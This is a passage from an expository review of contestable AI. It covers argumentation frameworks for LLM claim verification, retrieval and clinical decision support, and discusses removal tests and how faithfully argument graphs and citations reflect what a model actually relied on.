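The user can change a trust value and see the effect without reloading the scenario. Lowering the value for the reconnaissance team weakens everything it reported, and if trust falls far enough, the argument for the mission is accepted again. A smaller reduction may not affect the decision, which reverses only if the new trust value changes which attacks between arguments succeed.

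In the formal version of the example, the drone images are the only evidence that enemy fighters are in the area. The fighters' presence is a premise of both the argument for going ahead and the argument that the mission is unsafe, so removing the images eliminates both arguments. There is then no reason to proceed, but nothing shows that the mission would be dangerous. The decision is "do not proceed" both before and after the removal, so a commander who looked only at the decision would miss that the reason for it had changed.

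### Two reports with one origin

The informants and the reconnaissance team agree about the number of fighters. Agreement between sources is usually a reason for more confidence, but it would be a much weaker reason here if the team had looked for vehicles because of the informants' story, and weaker still if the team had only repeated that story.

Provenance can expose such cases, because the histories of the two reports lead back to the same source. Suppose the Twitter post about the *Lady Ada* had copied the article. The Twitter route would then depend on the article, the post and the two processing steps. This environment contains the whole environment of the article route, so the system would drop it from the label under the fourth of de Kleer's conditions, leaving only two routes. An analyst could then overturn the assertion by removing the transponder data and the article, without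 also having to remove the post.

Reports with a shared origin can still be partly independent. Suppose that a harbour master says the *Lady Ada* is in port, and two newspapers report it. The harbour master has a 0.7 chance of being right, and each newspaper has a 0.8 chance of passing the statement on accurately, independently of the other. Each report is then sound with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If we treated the two as separate evidence, as the DF-QuAD rule does, we would combine them into 1 − 0.44² ≈ 0.81. The correct probability that at least one report is sound is

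0.7 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.672

The second newspaper protects us against a misprint in the first, but not against a mistake by the harbour master. With ten newspapers, the DF-QuAD rule would give more than 0.999, although the true figure cannot exceed 0.7.

The problem is especially serious on social media. *CISpaces.org*, by Cerutti, Norman and colleagues, describes a later version of CISpaces that extracts claims from Twitter and groups them by how often people mention them. Their example uses about 400 posts from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, reworded to describe a virus outbreak and riots. The original posts included reports, later debunked, that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded.

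The number of mentions is a poor measure of support for such a claim. Cerutti and colleagues note that about 60% of the posts in another Twitter dataset, on the London riots, were retweets. At that rate, a hundred mentions would include only about forty original posts. Their tool links each claim to the post it came from, so an analyst can check the context and count original posts instead of mentions.

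Provenance can reveal a shared origin only if the record goes back far enough. A retweet links to the original post, but a rumour that someone retypes has no such link, and two witnesses who compared notes before giving their statements have separate entries in the file. Finding no common source in the record is therefore weak evidence that two reports are independent. Even when two reports do share a source, the second can still add evidence. If one of the newspapers sent a reporter to the harbour to look for the ship before printing the story, its report includes a new observation, which the record should also include.

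## How has this been applied to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) answers by predicting one piece of text after another, and its answer doesn't come with a list of statements that a user can point to and remove, as in case files, police rules and provenance logs. A user can ask for reasons, but these are also predicted text, and the answer might not change if one of them turned out to be wrong. Argumentation researchers, many of them at Imperial College London, propose that the LLM write and score the arguments, and that a fixed formula compute the verdict from them. A user can then change an argument and see how the verdict changes.

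### The case for contestable AI

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and the OECD's AI principles, which call for information that would let people challenge an outcome. Most AI systems produce an output, perhaps with an explanation, but offer no way to contest it.

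Leofante and colleagues give the example of a program that lends only to people in continuous employment, defined as having a job and no career breaks. A rejected applicant could contest the outcome, perhaps with evidence that an employer had encouraged the break for training. An applicant who had taken parental leave could contest the step from "took a break" to "not continuously employed". A regulator could contest the rule for all applicants. An applicant given only a ranking of the inputs by importance would learn that career breaks mattered, but not which step is worth disputing.

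Some explanations tell applicants what to change about themselves to get a different decision. Leofante and colleagues object that these ignore the possibility that the decision was wrong, for instance because it was based on wrong data. They think a contestable system needs four things: an explanation, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and redress, meaning the system can correct itself when an objection succeeds. A removal test helps with the explanation by showing which items are worth disputing, but it can't settle whether the objection is right.

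### Letting the model argue both sides

The best-known system of this kind comes from the same group. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use it to decide whether a claim is true:

1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and an argument against each of those, which makes seven arguments, counting the claim itself.
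2. The model gives each argument a base score. The claim either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets a score from the model too.
3. The DF-QuAD formulas compute the claim's final strength. If it is above 0.5, the system answers "true", and otherwise "false".

The third step doesn't involve the language model, so the same graph always gives the same verdict. The graph therefore shows exactly how the verdict follows from the arguments, but not why the model wrote those arguments or chose those scores.

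In one illustration, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the opposing argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. DF-QuAD gives this result only if the claim's base score was about 0.7. Freedman and colleagues don't run a removal test, but we can run one on these numbers.

| Arguments removed | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | True |
| Supporting argument | 0.21 | False |
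| Opposing argument | 0.96 | True |
| Both | 0.70 | True |

The supporting argument is decisive only because the opposing argument is present. The model's score for the claim was already above the threshold, so the system would also have answered "true" with no arguments at all, which a user might not realise.

If the claim starts at 0.5 instead, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments. In the shallow version, however, a user then learns very little from the removal test, because there is one argument on each side and removing the stronger one always reverses the verdict.

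### How accurate are the verdicts?

Freedman and colleagues built three sets of 500 claims from existing question-and-answer tests, half true and half false. TruthfulClaim tests common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared their system with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The seven main models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2023 and 2024, such as Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The table averages the results of these seven models.

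| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5, shallow | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5, deep | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| Arguments, model scores the claim, shallow | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Arguments, model scores the claim, deep | 73% | 65% | 58% |

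Freedman and colleagues conclude that their system performs comparably to chain of thought, which is fair for the versions in which the model scores the claim. But those versions are about as accurate as the model's confidence score without any arguments. When the claim starts at 0.5 and only the arguments count, accuracy drops by several points, and on the medical claims it is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The version whose verdict depends most on arguments a user can inspect is therefore the least accurate. A larger model, GPT-4o, showed the same pattern on MedClaim, with 85% accuracy for a direct question, 83% for the best version in which it scored the claim, and 76% for the best version that started at 0.5.

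These models are now far behind the best available. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* repeats the comparison with a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. Direct questioning was still more accurate, at 74.4% compared with 65.7% for the argumentative system. The test used the version that starts at 0.5, so the result probably understates what the method can do.

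The same paper then tests a version in which the model writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, scores their validity and relevance separately, and takes the claim's starting score from a second model built to give probabilities. This version reached 78.4%, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

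### What a user can change

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of DF-QuAD for their graphs. An argument counts as "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd.

- Raising the base score of a pro argument never weakens the claim, and raising that of a con argument never strengthens it.
- Adding a pro argument never weakens the claim, and adding a con argument never strengthens it.

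The second property implies that removing a pro argument never strengthens the claim. This holds because the graphs are trees, in which each argument has only one path to the claim, so no argument can count both for and against it. The property also makes decisive sets easier to find, because if a user removes only pro arguments and the claim fails, removing more of them can't reverse that.

"Never weakens" includes cases where there is no effect. For example, if one attacker with a strength of 1 has already reduced a claim's strength to 0, strengthening another attacker changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues show that another semantics, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of both properties.

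In their one worked example of contesting a verdict, a system using the model Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim from the StrategyClaim dataset because of an opposing argument with a score of 0.9. A user noticed fallacious reasoning in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) is an interactive version of the method.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* comes closer to a removal test, in a single case. The question was whether the side in favour of performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won over more of the audience in a debate. The claim's score rose from 0.385 to 0.526, so the system correctly answered yes. Two arguments in the graph supported the claim indirectly by objecting to opposing arguments, questioning whether emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. Setting the weights of their two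 links to zero, which has the same effect here as deleting them, lowered the score to 0.492 and reversed the verdict.

These arguments mattered because of what they attacked, like the anonymous note in the arson file. The paper doesn't report what happens when each one is removed separately, so we can't tell whether the pair is a decisive set or one alone would have been enough.

### Having a judge compare the arguments

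In the system of Freedman and colleagues, the model scores each argument separately, and it may simply like its own writing. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, try to address both problems. ART is short for Adaptive Reasoning Trees, and most of the team works at the American bank Capital One. A judge, which can be a different language model, compares every supporting argument with every opposing one and picks the more persuasive of each pair. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into strengths. If arguments *a* and *b* have strengths *θ*(*a*) and *θ*(*b*), the probability that *a* beats *b* is

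*θ*(*a*) / (*θ*(*a*) + *θ*(*b*))

In the main version, each argument's score is the average of this strength and the score the judge gave it in isolation. Formulas like those of DF-QuAD then propagate these scores up to the claim.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that ART outperforms strong baselines, but the comparison depends heavily on the judge. The table shows the accuracy of their main version on the same three sets of claims, using Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

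| Set-up | Medical | Strategy | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, chain of thought | 64.6% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
| ART, small model writes and judges | 56.0% | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| ART, small model writes, large model judges | 63.6% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| ART, large model writes and judges | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| Large model, direct question | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

When the small model did every step, it was less accurate than when it used chain of thought. Using the large model as a judge helped, but asking the large model directly produced more correct answers. Adding a second layer of arguments reduced the large model's accuracy on the strategy questions from 75.8% to 58.2%. This is a problem for removal tests, which are more informative to users when the graph is deeper.

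Comparing arguments with each other also complicates removal. The strengths of the arguments under the same parent add up to 1, so deleting one changes the others. Suppose two supporting arguments have strengths of 0.4 each and an opposing argument has 0.2. If we delete one supporting argument and keep the results of the remaining comparison, the other supporting argument rises to 0.67 and the opposing one to 0.33. The properties that Freedman and colleagues proved assume that the other base scores stay fixed, so they aren't guaranteed to hold here.

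Wadhwa and colleagues describe their verdicts as contestable, but their main experiments measure accuracy and don't test what happens when a user deletes or rescores an argument. ART allows arguments to be removed but doesn't test the effect of removing them.

### Arguments from retrieved documents

In the systems discussed so far, the language model writes the arguments itself, so removing one is not the same as doubting a source. Many LLM systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and the model reads them before answering. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats each retrieved document as an argument, so removing an argument corresponds to setting aside a document. This is much closer to what an investigator does with a case file.

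ArgRAG retrieves five or ten documents and gives each of them, and the claim, a base score of 0.5. A language model labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim, and the program drops the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining documents support or contradict each other, and the program adds those links in both directions. If *E*(*a*) is the total strength of the supporters of *a* minus that of its attackers, the quadratic energy semantics gives

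*σ*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) + (1 − *τ*(*a*)) × *h*(*E*(*a*)) − *τ*(*a*) × *h*(−*E*(*a*))

where *h*(*x*) = *x*² / (1 + *x*²) if *x* is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two linked documents affect each other, so the program starts from the base scores and updates all the strengths until they settle. It accepts the claim if its final strength is at least 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. Document 1 explains how caffeine improves attention and speeds up reactions. Document 2 reports studies in which coffee improved attention. Document 3 cites research showing that caffeine does not improve reaction time. Two other documents, on dementia and antioxidants, are irrelevant. The claim's final score is 0.67, so ArgRAG accepts it.

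A user who knows the studies might then change the score of document 1 to 0.1 and that of document 3 to 0.9. The claim's strength drops to 0.46, and ArgRAG rejects the claim. Zhu and colleagues work through only this kind of contestation and don't remove any documents. But their published strengths fit a graph in which documents 1 and 2 support each other and documents 1 and 3 attack each other, so we can use that graph to calculate the effect of removing a document.

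| Documents removed | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | True |
| 1 | 0.50 | True |
| 2 | 0.50 | True |
| 3 | 0.81 | True |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | False |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | True |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | True |

The only decisive set is documents 1 and 2 together. If a user removes just one of them, the evidence is exactly tied, and ArgRAG counts a tie as true, whereas Freedman and colleagues' system would count it as false. So in a borderline case, whether a document is decisive can depend on an arbitrary choice about ties, and a user who saw only the verdict would not know there was a tie.

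In the table, the claim has a strength of 0.60 with only document 1 in the file. Adding document 2 raises it to 0.81, partly because each document strengthens the other. The increase would be the same if document 2's information had been copied from document 1 and the model had labelled the two as supporting each other. ArgRAG has no record of where each document's information came from, so it can't correct for copying.

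Zhu and colleagues suggest that if the model fails to filter out an irrelevant document, a user could cancel it by setting its base score to 0. As in the loan example, this can differ from deleting the document. If we set document 2's base score to 0, support from document 1 still gives document 2 a strength of about 0.19, and the claim ends at 0.53 instead of the 0.50 it would have if document 2 were deleted.

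Deleting the document from the graph tests the graph, since all the other documents keep their labels. Testing the whole system means deleting the document before the model reads the documents and asking for the labels again, since the model could label the rest differently.

### Did ArgRAG's results hold up?

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two datasets. PubHealth contains public health claims, which they tested with evidence from Wikipedia. For RAGuard, which contains claims by US presidential candidates, the evidence came from Reddit and included much misinformation. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini with ten documents.

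| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Documents, model decides | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

Simply giving the model the documents made it less accurate, especially on health claims, but ArgRAG made it more accurate than it was unaided. ArgRAG also improved on the unaided answers of the other two models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Giving every document a starting score of 0.5 worked better than using the search program's relevance scores, probably because a document can match a query closely and still be wrong.

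The advantage did not carry over to a newer model and other data. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, ArgRAG with DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse than letting the model read the documents and decide, trailing by 3 to 16 percentage points across all six tests. Reading the documents did less harm to the newer model's accuracy, which rose in three of the six tests and fell by less than two percentage points in the other three. ArgRAG may therefore help mainly when a model handles contradictory evidence badly, although the datasets also differed.

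The same paper proposes an alternative in which the language model gives the final answer instead of the formula. When two documents contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and the cautious grounded semantics determines which to accept. The language model then answers using all the documents, their credibility scores, and a list of the accepted ones.

One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article attributed the tear to vomiting. The article's text scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. The model, which had answered "yes" from the documents alone, now correctly answered "no".

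On the dataset that contains this question, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.3% with ten documents. But a user who wanted to know whether the headline mattered would have to delete it and ask the model again. There is no theorem about which way the answer should move, as there is for a pro or con argument under DF-QuAD. The semantics also accepted every document, and so filtered nothing out, for 73% of the questions in this dataset and for 82% and 94% of those in the other two.

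### Correcting a rule for every patient

When a user corrects an argument in any of these systems, the correction applies to only one answer. The model writes new arguments for the next similar question and may repeat the mistake. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, which builds its graphs once and reuses them. The paper tests ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

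Dejl and colleagues used a language model to list the treatments mentioned in four clinical guidelines, then kept nine common ones, including surgery, the drug temozolomide and two courses of radiotherapy. For each treatment, the model wrote a general argument graph in which every argument has a base score and a condition that determines which patients it applies to. For instance, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a patient can manage daily life.

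For a new patient, a model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The program then deletes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments that attack or support it. DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

ArgEval deletes arguments for nearly every recommendation because they don't apply to the patient, not because anyone doubts them. A doctor who distrusted one of the guidelines would find it harder to see how it affected the recommendation, because ArgEval records which passages mention each treatment but not which passage each argument came from. To remove a guideline, the doctor would have to rebuild the graphs without it.

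### How ArgEval compared with a reasoning model

Dejl and colleagues generated 360 patient descriptions by combining different ages, Karnofsky scores, tumour locations, results of a genetic test and sexes. An algorithm informed and reviewed by an oncologist labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The main measure is the share of treatment scores that match these labels. This measure is lenient because the labels' score ranges overlap. For example, a score of 0.4 counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

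ArgEval was compared with two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a version of Freedman and colleagues' system adapted to several treatments. All three comparison systems could read the guidelines for each case.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Adapted argumentative LLM, four variants | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
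| ArgEval, eight variants | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

The best variant of ArgEval had the highest match rate of any method, and every variant generated less than half as much text as either reasoning model alone. But only two of the sixteen combinations of model and variant beat the reasoning model on its own. A hospital would have to choose a variant in advance, and the wrong choice could do serious harm, since any flaw in a general graph affects every patient it applies to. The variants in which the model also scored the treatment itself did particularly badly. Freedman and colleagues found the reverse for true-or-false claims, perhaps because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient.

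### What one patient's case corrected

Reusing graphs also has a benefit, which Dejl and colleagues demonstrate by correcting one patient's recommendations. They deliberately chose a mediocre variant, with a match rate of 80.1%. It ranked surgery and the longer course of radiotherapy above temozolomide, although neither suited the patient.

The radiotherapy graph contained the right objections, that a shorter course is usually better for elderly patients, but the supporting arguments outweighed them. Dejl and colleagues slightly raised the scores of the objections and lowered those of the supporting arguments. In the surgery graph, the program had deleted the right objections because it failed to infer that they apply to tumours in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. After Dejl and colleagues reworded the descriptions of two of the facts that the model extracts, the program kept the objections.

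These changes raised the match rate across all patients to 87.8%, just above that of the reasoning model alone. None of the argumentative systems above could have applied a correction to other patients in this way. However, the gain is partly due to the test, because a third of the 360 descriptions involve a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction about the thalamus was bound to affect many of them. Real patients differ in more ways than these descriptions do. Mistaken corrections would spread just as widely, so if a doctor lowered a score because of one unusual patient, the advice would change for everyone the argument covers.

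Dejl and colleagues report tests of rescoring and rewording in their case study, but not of removal. A user could delete an argument from a general graph and count how many recommendations changed, which would show how much the advice as a whole depends on that argument. This would take little compute in ArgEval, because DF-QuAD can recompute all 360 cases without calling a language model again.

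### Ranking several hypotheses

Most of these systems give users a verdict and let them challenge it. In 2023, Tim Miller of the University of Queensland proposed that AI should instead present several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, and leave the choice to the user. He called this Evaluative AI. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes QBAFs with weighted links as the formal basis for this approach and ranks the hypotheses by their final strengths.

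In their example, symptoms and test results support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. With every base score at 0.5 and every link at full weight, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. If the system had to recommend one treatment, a doctor would not see the tie. A doctor who sees it could change a symptom's score or a link's weight, or add a test result, and get a new ranking.

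Yin and colleagues list several principles that a ranking should satisfy. Two hypotheses with the same base score and the same evidence should rank equally, and additional evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank. The second principle can fail when hypotheses share evidence. Suppose one diagnosis has a base score of 0.5 and another has 0.4. A fever with a score of 0.8 supports both, with a link weight of 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second. DF-QuAD with weighted links then raises the first diagnosis to 0.58 and the second to 0.88. The fever supports the first diagnosis but moves it from first place to second, and removing the fever would restore the original order.

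Another principle is that small changes in the evidence should not cause large changes in the ranking. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing semantics guarantee this. Ties may make it difficult. When antivirals and antibiotics are both at 0.40, any change that affects them unequally puts one first.

The paper sets out a research programme that would let users remove evidence, but it reports no experiments testing this. Yin and colleagues also assume a correctly built graph, and concede that building one remains a major bottleneck in practice. Even with a correct graph, a user might add misleading evidence by mistake or to get a preferred answer. They suggest restricting who may contribute and weighting contributions by trust. The system would then need to assess the people who contest its evidence as well as the evidence.

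## Does the argument show what the AI model relied on?

An argument can be a good reason to accept an AI system's answer without being the reason the system gave that answer. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, illustrate the difference with an example. If we find nibbled cheese in the kitchen, the cheese is an argument that there was a mouse, and the mouse explains why the cheese is nibbled. The mouse is not an argument that the cheese is nibbled, because we can already see that it is. We usually argue to change someone's mind about a claim still in doubt, whereas we can explain things we already know to be true.

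A reason to believe a claim and the cause of a model's output both answer a "why" question, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose a language model is given the arson file and outputs "arson". "Why arson?" could mean "Why should I believe the fire was arson?" or "Why did the model output that?" The laboratory report might be an excellent reason to believe the fire was arson, even if the model output "arson" only because the folder was named "Arson cases". An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the output, so one that cited the laboratory report here would be convincing and right about the fire, but unfaithful.

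Whether an argument graph faithfully explains an answer depends largely on how the two are connected. A program can compute the answer from the graph, or extract the graph from a model simple enough for people to read. A language model can also write a graph to accompany its answer.

### Computing the verdict from the graph

Argumentative LLMs, ArgRAG and ArgEval all compute their verdicts by applying a fixed formula to a graph of arguments. Freedman and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as faithful, and Dejl and colleagues call them "faithful by construction". This is true of the step from the graph to the verdict. If deleting an argument from the graph reverses the verdict, the verdict depended on that argument.

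But the arguments and scores come from a language model, and Dejl and colleagues themselves write that the opacity of LLMs makes it impossible to explain their outputs faithfully. If the model gave the electrician's report a low score because the electrician had a foreign name, the graph would show the score and exactly how it affected the verdict, but not why the model gave that score.

A model could even settle on a verdict first and then write arguments and scores to fit, and the resulting graph would pass any test of the step from graph to verdict. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found some evidence that models settle on answers early. They studied language models trained to forecast news events and forced one of them to answer without any written reasoning. On 67% of test questions, it gave the same answer that it gave most often after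 reasoning. The reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Matching answers don't prove that the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it had already chosen, since good reasoning often confirms a sensible first guess. The forecaster also did not write argument graphs.

The same limit applies to more elaborate tests on the graph. *ARGORA* (2026) intervenes on individual links in a QBAF to find the most decisive chain of arguments. This explains why one chain prevailed over the others, but not why the model wrote the arguments. To learn that, an experimenter has to change what the model reads.

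### Extracting the argument from a simple model

A graph can describe the whole process if it comes from a model whose workings people can read. Berman, in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, uses a linear model that guesses from people's taste in music whether they are extraverted:

*ŷ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₘ*X*ₘ

Each *X* is a feature of the music, such as energy, on a scale where 0 is average. Each *β* is a weight the model has learned. The model predicts "extraverted" if *ŷ* is positive and "introverted" otherwise. If a feature pushes *ŷ* in the direction of the prediction, Berman's program treats it as a ground for the claim. The sign of the weight supplies the warrant, and the size of *βX* is the force of the argument.

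Suppose that *β*₀ is 0 and that the model uses three features.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Danceability | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Loudness | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The total is −0.4, so the model predicts "introverted". If a user asks why, the program shows the reason that the person likes high-energy music. If the user doesn't see the relevance, it also shows that people who like high-energy music are statistically more likely to be introverted. Setting energy to its average value would raise the total to +0.2 and reverse the prediction, but setting danceability to its average would not reverse it. A removal test on this argument predicts the model's behaviour exactly, because the argument restates the model's arithmetic.

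The warrant can still be wrong about people. The weight on energy describes its effect when the other features stay the same. If energetic music also tends to be loud and danceable, people who like it might be more extraverted overall, even though the model counts energy itself as a sign of introversion. The warrant would then describe the model faithfully but be false as a general statement, which would make it a bad justification for the model's conclusion.

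According to Berman, deep neural networks do not supply warrants in any obvious way. Standard explanation tools might show that a danceability score of 0.34 mattered most to a prediction, but they can't show whether the network learned a rule about everyone below some threshold or something about this score in combination with other features. A small network can be represented exactly as a graph, as in the earlier study of criminal risk ratings, but the arguments in that graph are neurons, which aren't expressed in words that a user could dispute.

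### Writing a graph to go with an answer

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that displays an argument map beside each answer. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's written rationale into a graph. In both systems, a language model produces the answer, rather than a formula applied to the graph.

Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that a map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation. They found that asking for maps did not systematically reduce accuracy compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but this doesn't show that the answers depended on the maps. They plan to test the maps' faithfulness by perturbing them.

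In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper this month. The map rates the claim that the researcher should accept at 40%. The researcher raises the score of an argument about spare capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, which changes the claim's rating to 52%. The researcher then submits this change with a note, and the model writes a new map. The new map rates the claim at 63% because it omits an objection that the note answered. The note contained new information, so the higher rating may be reasonable. But the model could write a different map, so the recalculated 52% did not predict its response.

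Removing evidence from the graph may not have the same effect as removing it from the model's input. Suppose a model answers "arson" and then draws a graph of the laboratory report, the electrician's report and the anonymous note. In the graph, removing the note leaves the claim undecided. But if the model based its answer on a document about the owner's debts, which it left out of the graph, deleting the note from its input might not change the answer.

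### Running the model again without a document

The direct way to find out what a model would do without a document is to run it again:

1. Use the graph to predict what should happen to the claim if the document is removed.
2. Delete the document from the model's input, including any title, summary or quotation that repeats its content. Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the model several times with the document and several times without it, since its answers can vary by chance.
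4. Compare the change in the answers with the prediction.

| | The model's answer changes | The model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The graph predicts a change** | The prediction is correct | The model may have another route to the answer, such as its memory or a document missing from the graph |
| **The graph predicts no change** | The document affects the model in a way that the graph omits | The prediction is correct |

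One correct prediction is weak evidence that the graph is faithful, because many graphs would have made the same prediction. Correct predictions of surprising results, such as the effect of removing the anonymous note, are stronger evidence.

The change need not be all or nothing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the influence of a document *d* on a claim *c* as a difference between two probabilities:

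Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses another common measure, the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If deleting a document reduces the probability of "arson" from 0.9 to 0.3, the first measure gives 0.6 and the second gives log 3. A fall from 0.003 to 0.001 also gives log 3 on the second measure, but only 0.002 on the first. A user who wants to know whether the verdict would change should therefore look at the probabilities themselves.

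*The Deterministic Horizon* applies its measure to an AI system that cites a paragraph to support a regulatory decision. The citation counts as valid only if removing the paragraph changes the decision. This test is too strict when two paragraphs contain the same rule, because removing either one leaves the other to support the decision, so neither citation would count as valid. Reruns therefore have to remove sets of documents, as removal tests on a graph also must.

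Deletion works well when only one document contains the answer. In a *ConSens* (2025) experiment, GPT-4o answered each question using three documents, including the one the question came from. The researchers kept the answer fixed, removed each document in turn and recalculated a score for how well the remaining documents grounded the answer. Removing the question's source document gave the lowest score in 89.43% of cases, compared with a third expected by chance.

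A similar test could check a whole ranking of the evidence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences from the input, starting with the ones a method rates most important, and measures how quickly the original answer becomes less probable. We could test an argument graph the same way by deleting evidence in the order given by its removal scores.

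A document can also matter without changing the answer. *CUE-R* (2026) perturbs retrieved items one at a time, by removing them and in two other ways. Besides the answer, it checks the model's grounding, the error in its confidence and the trace of its work.

### What if the model already knows the fact?

Deleting a document from a model's input does not delete what the model learned in training. If we remove a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the model will still answer "Paris". In an argument based only on that document, the claim would lose its support, but we would be wrong to predict from this that the model's answer would change.

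Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when given documents. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, rather than deleting it, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false date had followed the passages, while one that gave the original had used its memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory.

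The models' citations did not show whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. The four models with 3 billion parameters or more gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The standard automated check, which tests whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

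Their results also show that deleting passages can fail to reveal their influence. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims without any passages, so deleting them would not have changed those answers, and a removal test would suggest that the passages had no influence. Yet when the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value in 191 of the 220 cases.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether deleting passages could distinguish claims a model based on its memory from claims it based on the passages. They scored each method on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. The method of removing passages one at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, a more elaborate method that makes 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. They suggest that deleting a passage removes support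 for a claim without forcing the model to choose between two values. If another passage or the model's memory supplies the same value, little changes.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adapts deletion scores to this problem. It adds up the positive effects of removing each of *k* pieces of context, and counts a piece as real support if its share of the total is at least 1/*k*. The shares add up to 1, so at least one piece passes whenever any removal has a positive effect, however small. The rule would therefore count some of the context as real support even if the model already knew the answer almost perfectly.

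As with the anonymous note, replacing a fact tests something different from deleting it. Replacement shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory when the two conflict, and the result depends on how far apart they are. Qwen2.5-7B drew 4.6% of its claims from memory when the false date was off by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. A model that ignores an absurd date in a passage may still rely on that passage when the date is plausible. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passage and the one from memory, and objected to the source.

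In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles. A model could get the right year from a title containing "2016 Summer Olympics", and the researchers would have counted that answer as memory. This mistake roughly doubled the measured rates. Someone who deletes a report but leaves its title in the file could make a similar mistake.

### Can we ask the model what it used?

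In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether an answer came from the supplied document or from their own knowledge. A model might answer "Paris" in two runs but name the document as its source only in the run where the document supports that answer.

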